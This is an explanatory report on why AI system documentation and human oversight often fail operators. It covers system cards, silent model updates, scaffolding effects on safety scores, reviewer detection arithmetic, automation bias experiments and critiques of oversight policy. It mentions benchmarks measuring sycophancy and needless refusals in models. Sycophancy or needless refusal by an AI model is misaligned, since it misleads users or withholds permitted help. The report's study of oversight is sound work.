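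These figures come from different years and different kinds of product, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Yang and colleagues also checked 80 widely used projects and found persistently low coverage of feedback, a category that includes how to report errors and incidents. Healthcare and legal projects documented governance somewhat better than other projects did, except for feedback.

The remedy Yang and colleagues propose could make the problem worse. They weight each item by the share of 240 existing projects that already document it, and advise teams with limited time to start with the highest-weighted items. They state that the weights measure common practice, not importance. Still, a team following this advice would start with the items that projects most often document, and might put off the incident-reporting details because so few other projects include them.

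## Why can an accurate and complete document still leave an operator unable to act?

Even if a developer truthfully filled in every field that the audits found empty, the operator could still face seven problems, because the developer describes a system in general and in advance, while the operator has to decide what to do about one output now. Researchers and engineers have proposed remedies, mostly better documents. Several would help a good deal, but each depends on something a document can't supply.

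### The model and the system around it

Developers often test a model by sending it questions and scoring the answers. The operator runs that model inside a larger system that has its own instructions, search tools, archives and filters. Any of these can change what the model does or how much harm it can cause.

Suppose a law firm has an assistant that searches the firm's files and summarises what it finds. A trainee asks about a client and gets a summary of a confidential merger. The model did its job well, but somebody had given the search tool access to the wrong folder. The model card could be accurate and complete without mentioning that folder. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that the risk of such an assistant often depends more on access rights, connected data sources and stored results than on the model.

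In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how well a bare model's safety scores carry over to a larger system. Gringras gave six leading models four tests, covering bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models produced 60,112 scored answers, both directly and through three kinds of scaffold, the software that organises a model's work. Two scaffolds lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 percentage points each. The third, which splits a task among several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points.

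The scores seem to have fallen mainly because the splitting software dropped the multiple-choice options, so the copies answered an open question and a final step turned their answers back into a choice. Format alone can move these scores by about 5 to 20 points, so the fall doesn't establish that the models became more dangerous. But a buyer can't assume that a score in a model card holds for the same model in a different product. Applying the score to an agent requires an even bigger assumption. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that the model inside an agent receives input very different in scale and complexity from test questions, though the paper describes its evidence as preliminary.

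A deployer can look for this gap by listing the parts of its own system that do not appear in the test report, since nobody has shown how those parts affect the results.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat propose generating system cards from the software pipeline, the chain of tools engineers use to build and release a product. At each release, a script collects the model version, filter settings, hosting set-up, test results and known hazards from where engineers already keep them. The pipeline then checks the card against a fixed template, signs it and gives it a version number. A company could block any release whose card lists a hazard without a mitigation.

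Such a card would cover much more of the system than a model card does, and engineers would spend less time keeping it current. But the vendor's pipeline doesn't cover the customer's configuration. If the law firm connects its archive after buying the assistant, the archive won't appear in the vendor's card. Even a complete list of components doesn't show how they behave together.

### A document about last year's version

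Employers in New York City can rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined how much can change in that time, using a different task in which language models decided whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in their names, pronouns and universities. Facchini audited four models in September 2025. A year later, the providers had retired two, and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth was still sold under the same date-stamped name, but when Facchini sent it the same prompts, its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

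The preference persisted in every model that Facchini tested, so the old audit was still a fair warning. But its figures were out of date, and a customer couldn't have learned this by rereading it.

Providers often don't announce changes to their models. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer access to their own models. Seven published safety figures, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety report. Anthropic came closest, by naming the fixed version it had evaluated. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in nineteen months. A provider can also keep the same model but change a filter, the hidden instructions or the rules for choosing which model handles a request.

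Outsiders can detect some changes to model services. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, which customers might have expected to be more stable.

It is a bad sign when a safety document gives a product name instead of a version number. A safety report on "GPT-5" covers a family of models, but a customer's request goes to one particular version. It also matters whether the customer's logs record which version answered. In 2025 Facchini's own software didn't record this, so to identify the versions later, Facchini had to rely on the old code and, for three of the models, on billing records.

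Abraham and Bucknall propose a different duty for each kind of change. A large shift in what a model can do or refuses to do would require a new evaluation. Smaller measurable drift would require an update to the documentation, and a changed component, such as a filter, would require a logged disclosure. They admit that providers could tune a model to the reference tests and let it drift elsewhere. Verifying the version seems easier, since the hosting company Replicate already labels each version with a code computed from its contents. Customers can use the code to check that they are still using the version they tested.

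Even a prompt notice of a change is of limited use to an operator on a night shift. If she learns that the vendor changed a filter on Tuesday, she knows to look more carefully but doesn't know where.

### Average results and single cases

Suppose one scan in ten shows a bleed, and the hospital's tool flags 90% of scans with a bleed and 5% of scans without one. Out of 1,000 scans, it will flag 90 of the 100 that show a bleed, along with 45 of the other 900. Of the 865 scans it doesn't flag, ten show a bleed.

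Even if the vendor reported all of this accurately, the radiologist would know that about one in 87 unflagged scans needs urgent attention, but not which ones. To be sure of finding them in time, she would have to treat all 865 as urgent, which would make the tool useless to her.

Averages can also hide large differences between models. When Gringras ran the sycophancy test through the scaffold that splits up tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower than without it, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. A buyer of either model would learn very little from the average for all six models.

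The same can happen within one model. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) describes a medical update that also changes a tenth of a model's legal answers. If the new answers are correct as often as the old ones, the update passes any test that counts correct answers. The paper reports such changes after medical and legal updates to its two main models, and in ten publicly available modified models. A solicitor who checked the model's answer to a question last month could get a different answer today, even though the published accuracy has not dropped.

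They propose that developers declare in advance where an update may change a model's answers. The operator would then monitor live use for changes anywhere else, without needing to know the correct answers. This would alert the solicitor's firm that a medical update had changed the model's answers on legal work, but not show whether the old or new answers were right.

The document is full of percentages, but nothing on the operator's screen separates a doubtful output from a sound one. A confidence score for each output comes closer to what she needs, provided the score is lower when the tool is wrong.

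### Risks without a warning sign

A vendor may write, truthfully, that its triage assistant can underestimate how ill older patients are. A nurse who reads this has a reason to worry but doesn't know when to overrule the assistant. She needs a sign she can observe and a threshold for acting on it.

Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes to write such rules in a form that software can apply while an agent is running. A Policy Card specifies what the agent may do, what it may not do and what it must pass to a person. In Mavračić's example for a triage assistant, the agent may suggest routine care only if:

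- it has the patient's vital signs;
- its risk estimate is below 0.6;
- its confidence is at least 0.8;
- no red-flag symptom is present.

The system must pass the case to a person if any vital signs are missing, or if a patient aged 65 or over has chest pain. The second condition turns the vague warning about older patients into a usable rule, at least for chest pain. The system may never issue a diagnosis or a prescription. The card also sets a target median of 15 minutes for clinicians to take over and review cases.

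For somebody on shift, this is much better than a paragraph on limitations, but the numbers need a basis. Mavračić provides worked examples and a program that checks whether a card is complete and consistent, but reports no field trial. The program could pass a card whether its confidence threshold is 0.3 or 0.8. The rules also depend on the assistant's own estimates, so if it confidently rates a very ill patient as low-risk, and no other rule applies, nobody gets an alert. And even with a median of 15 minutes, some patients could wait for hours.

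A document can describe a risk accurately without telling the operator how to recognize it. For example, "Performance may degrade" doesn't tell her what to look for. A deployer can find such gaps by asking the operator what she would see if each risk in the document were happening.

Sometimes nobody thought to document the first sign of a problem. Sidhpurwala and colleagues imagine a health chatbot that gives dangerous advice when users mention celebrity wellness trends. The staff learn of the problem from a spike in complaints and downvotes. They add the hazard to the system card only after fixing it, so the entry is useful only for later incidents.

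### Assumptions that nobody in operation can check

Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety plan relies on somebody inside who can take over if heavy rain blinds the sensors. The plan no longer works if a family uses the car to send its children to school alone. Another car might pull over and wait for instructions when something goes wrong, which is sensible if a passenger is there to notice but may fail if the car is delivering parcels.

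In both cases the document still describes the car accurately, but the car is now used differently. The family and the delivery company know about the change but have probably never read the safety plan.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires companies to use safety performance indicators to check whether the claims in a safety case still hold. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to revise its argument. A camera's 1% miss rate isn't an indicator by itself, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the other sensors and on where the vehicle drives.

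An indicator could have helped the hospital. The vendor's safety case might include the claim that all scans come from scanner models on which the vendor tested the tool. Image files normally record the scanner's model, so the hospital could have set an alert for the first scan from any other model. It would have received that alert on the new scanner's first day, possibly before the tool missed anything. Engineers call this a leading indicator because it gives a warning before harm occurs. A lagging indicator, such as the number of missed bleeds, records harm that has already happened. UL 4600 doesn't allow companies to rely on lagging indicators alone.

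In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) looked for ways in which using indicators to monitor safety claims could fail. A claim can be false while its indicator stays within its threshold. A large safety case contains too many claims to monitor them all. Even when an indicator does cross its threshold, the company may not have time to find the cause and respond before someone gets hurt. Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the indicators themselves, for instance by recording every loss that occurred without an earlier warning. This should improve the indicators over time, but only after losses have occurred.

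Some indicators also give an operator watching a single vehicle nothing to act on. Koopman and Kane describe a company that has allowed for one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. The operator can't tell whether an incident is the one the company expected or part of a trend, because that requires records from the whole fleet.

A deployer can look for unchecked assumptions by underlining every "provided that" in the document and writing next to it who would find out if the condition stopped being true. A condition with no name next to it suggests that nobody is checking it. This method misses assumptions that seemed too obvious to write down, as the presence of an adult in the car might have seemed.

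### An overseer without the means

In *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners about 20 AI systems in use and worked with them to diagram each workflow. They sorted the systems by whether and how a person could affect the final output. They had expected to find fully automated systems and systems in which a person handles every output, but they also found systems they call conditionally autonomous, in which some outputs take effect without anyone seeing them first.

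Their example is a made-up social media platform whose AI system removes a post without human involvement when it is confident enough that the post breaks the rules, and sends only the less certain cases to a moderator. The platform could truthfully write that human moderators review its decisions. But the moderators can't stop the system from wrongly removing a post it is confident about, because they never see those posts.

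It helps to ask what the named overseer can change without consulting anyone, and on which screen. If the only answer is a job title, the organisation has probably included a person "to check a box", as Manheim and Homewood put it.

Manheim and Homewood offer a form with seven fields for documenting each method of oversight or control. How much it helps depends on who fills it in. Suppose an agent pays a company's supplier invoices. One risk is that a fraudster sends a forged notice of new bank details.

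| Field | Useless entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Human-in-the-loop review | Hold on payments to changed bank accounts |
| Time-scope and type | During operation; human control | During operation; human control. The agent queues payments from 9:00 and the bank sends them at 16:00. |
| Risks mitigated | Incorrect payments | Paying a fraudster who has forged a change of bank details |
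| Human involvement | Trained staff monitor the agent. | The accounts clerk phones the supplier on the number in last year's contract. The clerk can hold any payment without a manager's approval. |
| Feasibility conditions | Adequate staffing | At most 15 changed accounts a day; old and new details side by side on the screen; a clerk at work until 16:00 |
| Failure modes | Human error | The agent fails to mark an account as changed; the supplier doesn't answer; the clerk skips calls on busy days. |
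| Review plan | Periodic review | The finance manager compares the call log with the changed accounts every month, and again after any software update. |

Every entry in the middle column could be true, but each could also describe almost any AI system in almost any company, so it probably won't help anyone. The entries in the right column are specific enough that they could turn out to be false, so if 40 suppliers change their details in one day, the clerk can see that the arrangement has stopped working and ask for help before 16:00.

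Even an accurate and complete form can't give the clerk the power to hold a payment. Somebody has to set that permission in the payment software, and a manager has to back the clerk when a supplier complains about late payment. The form has no separate field for authority or access. They can go under human involvement, but a careless author may not think to include them.

Manheim and Homewood also propose a maturity model, adapted from one by Microsoft, with five levels of supervision:

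1. The team doesn't define the risks, or uses controls without measuring whether they work, and it publishes nothing about the process.
2. The team publicises its safety measures, but they don't address key risks.
3. The team publicly and correctly matches risks to methods of supervision, but doesn't monitor all the important risks.
4. The team adds an analysis of trade-offs and suitable mitigations, but covers only some phases of development or lacks continuous monitoring and planned reviews.
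5. The team covers all appropriate risks, publishes its measures before even internal use, and monitors for new uses, risks and changes.

The model would probably correctly place the company that wrote the middle column near the bottom. The higher levels depend mostly on good process and publication. A company could meet the description of level 5 even if its clerk missed half the forgeries, while a small firm with an excellent clerk and no public documents would struggle to get past level 2.

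They also suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation, a simple measure that gets closer to results. Suppose 90% of forged changes reach the clerk's list, the clerk recognises 60% of those, and the company stops 80% of the payments that the clerk recognises. The company then prevents only about 43% of the fraudulent payments (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8), even though each rate looks tolerable by itself. It can't get any of these rates from the form and has to measure them in practice.

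### Who gets the document

Suppose the vendor listed the tested scanners in the instructions for use, as it should, and the hospital's procurement office filed the instructions with the contract. Two years later, the radiology manager orders a new scanner without having seen the list. The vendor did its duty by giving the instructions to the deployer, but the deployer is an organisation, and the people in it who needed the list didn't have it.

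Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that companies should begin with who will read a disclosure and what that reader has to decide. They don't think a single report can serve every reader. They focus mainly on investors and policymakers and don't use operators as an example, but the principle suits operators well. The radiologist has to decide whether to trust the tool's ranking tonight, and she may have only a minute. One page listing the tested scanners, the known signs of a misread scan and the phone number of someone who can switch off the tool would serve her better than the whole file.

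Companies don't have to write that page from scratch. If the pipeline generates system cards, as Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose, operations staff can link their emergency instructions to the card's list of known hazards, and procurement can use the same data to answer its questionnaires. But somebody still has to decide which extracts to produce, and vendors may prioritize the one that helps them sell the product.

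The simplest way to check whether operators can get to a document when they need it is to ask one to find the relevant page during a shift. If she has to email procurement for it, she won't have it in time to act on it.

An outside assessor could also discover the problem by interviewing her. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a method that starts with a table of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life and includes interview questions for each group, including end users. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and asked six experts for their views. They consider the results encouraging but early. At the hospital, such an interview could reveal that the night staff had never seen the scanner list. The hospital would still have to get the list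 to them and to anyone who joins the night shift later.

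## How much can a human operator catch and stop in time?

Even an operator who has the right page of the document, the authority to act on it and a working override will miss some errors, notice others too late and question many correct outputs. A few numbers are enough to estimate roughly how often each will happen.

### A day's arithmetic

Manheim and Homewood suggest the product of coverage, detection and remediation as a simple measure of supervision. This measure needs careful reading when a system makes many decisions and few of them are wrong. Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system that makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 1% are wrong. Staff review a random 80% of the decisions. They recognise 70% of the errors they see and mistakenly flag 5% of the correct decisions. The agency corrects 90% of the recognised errors before they affect a claimant.

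| | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions the system makes | 100 | 9,900 |
| Decisions staff review | 80 | 7,920 |
| Decisions staff flag | 56 | 396 |
| Errors the agency corrects in time | 50 | – |

Of every 100 errors, the agency stops about 50 (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504). Another 20 never reach a reviewer, reviewers miss 24, and they catch five or six too late to stop them.

At two minutes each, about 8,000 reviews a day take about 267 hours, the full working day of 33 people. The reviewers raise 452 flags, of which 56 (about 12%) are real errors. Somebody has to look into all 452, and a supervisor who finds nothing wrong with seven flags out of eight may well stop looking closely.

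The product doesn't include false alarms, but they can cancel the benefit. If staff wrongly changed one in eight of the 396 sound decisions they had flagged, they would cause about as many errors as they stopped.

The three rates also affect one another. If a manager orders the same staff to review every decision, they will have 96 seconds for each instead of two minutes. If their detection rate then falls from 70% to 56%, the agency will stop the same number of errors as before.

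The agency could gain more by choosing what to review. Suppose the system's confidence scores are good enough that 80 of the 100 errors fall among its 2,000 least confident decisions. Staff could review only those and stop the same 50 errors in about 67 hours, with 96 false alarms instead of 396. But nobody would review the errors the system makes confidently.

### The time condition

Whether staff correct an error in time depends on how long they need and how long they have. An intervention prevents the harm only if:

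time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < intervention window

The intervention window is the time between the first visible sign of a failure and the harm. Manheim and Homewood warn of a speed mismatch, in which the harm occurs before a person can understand the situation and react.

The accounts clerk who phones suppliers about changed bank details has plenty of time to stop a payment, because the bank doesn't send the day's payments until 16:00. If the company switched to instant payments, the clerk would have only seconds. The clerk's training and authority, and the form that describes them, would stay the same, but the clerk could no longer stop a payment in time.

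Average times can mislead. Even if the clerk needs 20 minutes on average and usually has several hours, the clerk will fail when the forged notice arrives at 15:50 or the supplier doesn't call back until the next day. The company needs to know the share of cases in which all four steps fit inside the window, which is the 90% in the agency's calculation. Aircraft designers face a similar problem when they make assumptions about how quickly a pilot will react.

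Some processes run too fast for anyone to step in. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, where engineers have to set the limits in advance. Even with enough time, an operator may not understand what they are watching. A programmer may have hours to look at an AI system's changes to a complex program, but even the people who develop such a program often can't tell what a change will do. Manheim and Homewood think watching these changes as they happen is meaningless, and point to software tests and formal proofs instead.

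An organisation can also lengthen the window. The benefits agency could hold every decision for a day, which would give staff longer to find the 100 wrong ones but would delay the other 9,900. The delay might be worthwhile for decisions to stop somebody's payments but not for decisions to start them.

### Telling errors from sound outputs

The 70% detection rate in the agency's example depends on both the overseer's sensitivity and her response bias. Sensitivity is how well she can tell errors from sound outputs, and response bias is how readily she reports an error, given the evidence she perceives. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) separates the two using signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for judgements based on uncertain evidence.

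Suppose every output gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong outputs tend to look more suspicious than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the groups, and the reviewer's threshold is the level of suspicion at which she raises a flag. If the impressions in each group follow bell curves of equal width, sensitivity (written d′) is:

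d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. For the agency's staff, d′ is 0.524 − (−1.645), or about 2.2. If they keep the same sensitivity but move their threshold, the results change a great deal:

| When staff raise a flag | Errors they catch, out of 80 | False alarms, out of 7,920 | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
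| Only on strong suspicion | 35 (44%) | 79 (1%) | 31% |
| As in the example | 56 (70%) | 396 (5%) | 12% |
| On slight suspicion | 72 (90%) | about 1,480 (19%) | 5% |

Telling staff to miss fewer errors may only lower their threshold for raising an alarm. They would then catch 16 more errors a day but raise more than 1,000 extra false alarms. To reduce both misses and false alarms, the agency has to increase their sensitivity, for instance by showing them better information or training them on typical errors.

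Langer and colleagues apply the same analysis to unfair outputs, but the organisation must first choose a standard of fairness to determine what counts as an error. Two overseers with different standards could flag different job applicants even if both were equally attentive.

The usefulness of a flag also depends on the base rate, meaning how common errors are in the first place. If p is the share of decisions that are wrong, H the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then:

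share of flags that are real = pH ÷ (pH + (1 − p)F)

With the agency's numbers, this means 12% of flags are real. If the developer improves the system so that only 0.1% of its decisions are wrong, claimants are much better off, because about five errors a day get through instead of 50. But with the same staff, only about 1.4% of flags are now real. Reviewers raise roughly 400 false alarms to find five or six errors, and they might understandably begin to doubt their own suspicions.

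A detection rate of 70% may be too high. *EduPanel* (2026), which presents an AI system that rates teaching videos, planted errors among the system's ratings and asked experts whether they agreed with each one. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. By the formula above, their sensitivity was about 1.1, half that of the agency's imaginary staff. At those rates, the agency would stop only 32 of its 100 errors, and about 4% of the flags would point to real errors.

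Larger errors were easier to find, but the experts still missed many. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. Rating a lesson takes more judgement than checking a bank account number, so these figures won't apply to every job. On the other hand, about a quarter of the ratings in the test were wrong, and rarer errors are usually harder to catch.

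### Rare errors and long shifts

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) tested a way to counter this effect on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. Participants looked for blasts, a type of immature blood cell, which made up 20% of the unlabelled images throughout. The study varied how often blasts appeared among the images for which participants got feedback on their answers. Participants missed fewer blasts when half the feedback images showed blasts. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

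These participants were labelling images, not overseeing an AI system, and a 20% rate is far above the agency's 1%. But the result suggests that people set their threshold partly by what they are used to seeing, and that an organisation can shift it. Seeded failures, which are known errors that an organisation hides in an operator's normal work, might shift her threshold as well as testing her.

The problem is much older than current AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Bainbridge observed that companies install an automatic system because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. She concluded that this "human monitor has been given an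 impossible task," who can't verify in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

A radiologist who can read the scan herself has evidence that doesn't come from the tool, so "impossible" is too strong a word for her task. The word fits better when the computer weighs more data than a person could check. Even where oversight is possible, Gaube and colleagues point out that it often involves long stretches of passive watching, which people do badly, and that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly.

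### Following the machine, and ignoring it

Automation bias lowers an overseer's sensitivity because the output she is supposed to judge also influences her judgement. The EDPS describes an experiment, published in *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms while an AI system suggested a category for each. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong.

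The same thing happened in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) with a bias that was invisible in any single case. The researchers had 528 people choose job candidates in 1,526 scenarios. Participants had four minutes per scenario to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. The work histories were of similar quality, and the researchers signalled race through names and membership of student or heritage groups. They assigned each participant one scenario without AI, one with recommendations from an unbiased simulated system, and two with recommendations from a biased one. In the most extreme version, the biased system recommended only white candidates for well-paid jobs and only non-white candidates for badly paid ones, or the reverse.

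Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased system. When the system favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. Previous experience with hiring or AI made no difference. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor followed them in some conditions.

The candidates were about equally good, so following the system never meant choosing somebody plainly worse. Participants had little reason to object to any one recommendation and saw too few to notice a pattern. The experiment is therefore better evidence about hidden bias than about obviously bad advice.

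A larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre used professionals and found much weaker reliance. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose somebody who had done well.

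One group decided alone, another had advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. Even when the system graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, participants chose that applicant about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

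However, the professionals followed the generic system as readily as the fair one. Those who decided without AI favoured women, while those who used the generic system discriminated against women and Italians. The fair system removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. People can ignore an AI system nearly half the time and still pass on its discrimination, because a slight influence in the same direction on every choice adds up.

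This probably also best explains why the two hiring experiments got different results. Wilson and colleagues' participants had almost nothing but the recommendation to distinguish the candidates, while the professionals could see differences in education, income and interview scores and had their own views about them. How far people follow an AI system depends heavily on what else they can base a decision on, so an organisation can't assume its operators will follow a system at the rate measured in someone else's experiment.

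The *EduPanel* experts were even less willing to change their minds. After seeing the AI ratings, they changed only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, so they resisted correct ratings about as much as incorrect ones.

### Explanations and warnings

Explanations of a system's output are a popular way to help overseers spot faulty reasoning, but they can also make a bad recommendation sound reasonable. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, some with the help of machine-learning recommendations. The clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often when a recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The EDPS adds that explanation tools mostly clarify routine decisions, whereas overseers are most needed for unusual ones.

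The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had explanations too. On the generic system's screen, an applicant could get two plus signs for being male or two minus signs for being female. The discrimination was visible, yet participants followed that system as much as the other. The experiment had no group without explanations, so Gaudeul and colleagues can't say whether the signs helped a little, but the signs clearly didn't solve the problem. Explanations may work better elsewhere, since Wilson and colleagues cite research in which they were more valuable for difficult tasks.

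Another remedy is to warn people about automation bias. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable overseers to "remain aware" of this bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. However, they have several doubts about how the awareness requirement will work.

Their main objection is that the Act gives the duty of awareness to the provider, who controls only the system's design. Automation bias arises among the deployer's staff, and research traces it to motivation, organisation and context as well as system design. A vendor can put a warning on the hospital's screen, but it can't give the radiologist fewer scans to read. The deployer does have to choose competent, trained overseers, which may partly make up for this.

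Enforcement would also be hard, because a regulator can't prove that an overseer relied too much on an AI system without knowing what the right decision was. A later scan can confirm a missed bleed, but the right decision in a job interview may be impossible to establish, since nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have performed. Laux and Ruschemeier would like technical standards under the Act to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. They also ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of requiring only awareness of it.

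Experiments have had mixed results on whether awareness of bias helps. Gaudeul and colleagues told participants beforehand that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate, but the participants still relied on it. In the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, however, non-experts doing a simulated medical task picked up less of the AI's bias if they were warned. The warning worked about equally well whether the AI tended to raise false alarms or to miss cases. Wilson and colleagues also found that participants who first took a test of their own unconscious associations were up to 13% more likely to select candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes.

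So being aware of the bias can reduce it for the length of an experiment. But a radiologist would have to stay aware of it through months of night shifts in which the tool is nearly always right, and each correct output gives her more reason to trust it. It would be unsafe to assume that a warning from her induction training will still reduce her bias by then.

### Does an oversight requirement excuse bad systems?

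In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues from earlier evidence of this kind that people mostly can't do what oversight policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look legitimate. The policies are meant to protect the public, but in his view they make harmful systems easier to adopt. An agency can justify a controversial algorithm by saying that a person has the last word, and the agency and its vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong.

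Walter (2023) makes a similar case against the AI Act's reliance on human monitors. In one online experiment Walter describes, participants could neither identify nor improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations. Walter concludes that organisations should use human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in that particular case.

The evidence supports a weaker version of Green's first step. Overseers catch some errors, and the *EduPanel* experts caught nearly half. Whether that is good enough depends on what would have happened without oversight. If the benefits agency would have run its system even without reviewers, they spare about 50 claimants a day from an error. If the agency's lawyers approved the system only because staff would review its decisions, then oversight has helped expose another 50 claimants a day to errors that nobody stops. The comparison should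 also include the mistakes officials made before there was any system.

This makes Green's second step harder to prove than the first, because it depends on what an agency would have done without the promise of oversight. The EDPS nonetheless worries about the same mechanism, and its list of 12 common but mistaken assumptions includes the belief that human oversight can make up for a system's defects. An organisation that believes this may test the system less thoroughly because it expects staff to catch whatever is wrong.

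Several of the other assumptions concern what the overseer can do. Organisations assume that a system will hand over control when it meets an unusual case, although many systems can't detect when a case is beyond what they can handle. They also assume that a decision isn't automated if a person confirms it, but the EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

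The EDPS cites Poland's public employment service as an example of overseers having authority only in name. From 2014 to 2019, the service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers could override the result, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The EDPS also discusses Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly pursued welfare recipients for debts, and blames targets that put the number of debt notices ahead of their accuracy.

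These cases support Green's worry, but if oversight fails because of how an organisation arranges the work, it might succeed under a better arrangement. The Polish managers, for example, could have allowed overrides and given the advisers more time.

### Better jobs and checks on the overseers

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes a study in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many of the experts tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake they thought the system was prone to, or to concentrate on borderline marks.

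Concentrating on borderline marks resembles the benefits agency's option of reviewing only the lowest-confidence decisions, which cut the work by three quarters in the example. The experts also wanted clear responsibilities, some insight into how the system reached its marks, and contact with colleagues doing the same job. The researchers used these requests and research on job satisfaction to write 12 recommendations for designing an overseer's screen. The recommendations seem sensible, but the workshops were meant to identify what overseers need, and someone still has to test whether the resulting screens help people catch more errors. The EDPS adds some conditions that screen design can't provide, including enough time for each review, stable contracts and no penalty for overriding the system. The EDPS (2026) has since published a checklist on human intervention.

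Another reply to Green is that oversight should rely less on the individual overseer and more on the institution around her. Green favours this too. Under Green's proposal, an agency must show that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit that evidence to public review, before adopting an algorithm.

Institutions can also check the overseers once the system is running, most simply by adding a second reviewer. If two of the benefits agency's reviewers independently check each decision and either can raise a flag, they will catch 91% of the errors that reach them instead of 70%. Their false-alarm rate will almost double, to nearly 10%, and the work will take 533 hours a day. If a flag counts only when both agree, they will catch 49% of the errors, but about two thirds of the flags will be real. These figures assume that the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If the same plausible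 output fools both of them, the second reviewer will double the work and improve the results very little.

Gaudeul and colleagues recommend reviewing overrides. In their experiment, professionals sometimes overruled the fair system in favour of applicants they preferred, so an override can introduce discrimination as well as remove it. The 13 participants interviewed said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the system, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

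That kind of feedback has to come from somebody who can see many decisions and their outcomes. A hiring department that compares a year of recommendations could discover that its system recommends mostly white men for the best-paid jobs, which no recruiter could learn from five résumés. It could then correct the system and perhaps reconsider some rejected applicants. Such a check suits harms that build up slowly and that an organisation can partly reverse. It would do less for the patient at the bottom of the radiologist's worklist, whose chance for treatment may pass before morning.

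## What happened when approved aircraft and driverless cars needed human help?

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner and Waymo's robotaxis both passed reviews that dealt with how people would help when something went wrong. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a certain fault and respond within seconds, an assumption that failed in two crashes that killed 346 people. Waymo relied on remote staff being free when its cars needed guidance. This arrangement failed during a power cut in San Francisco, where stalled cars blocked streets and delayed an ambulance.

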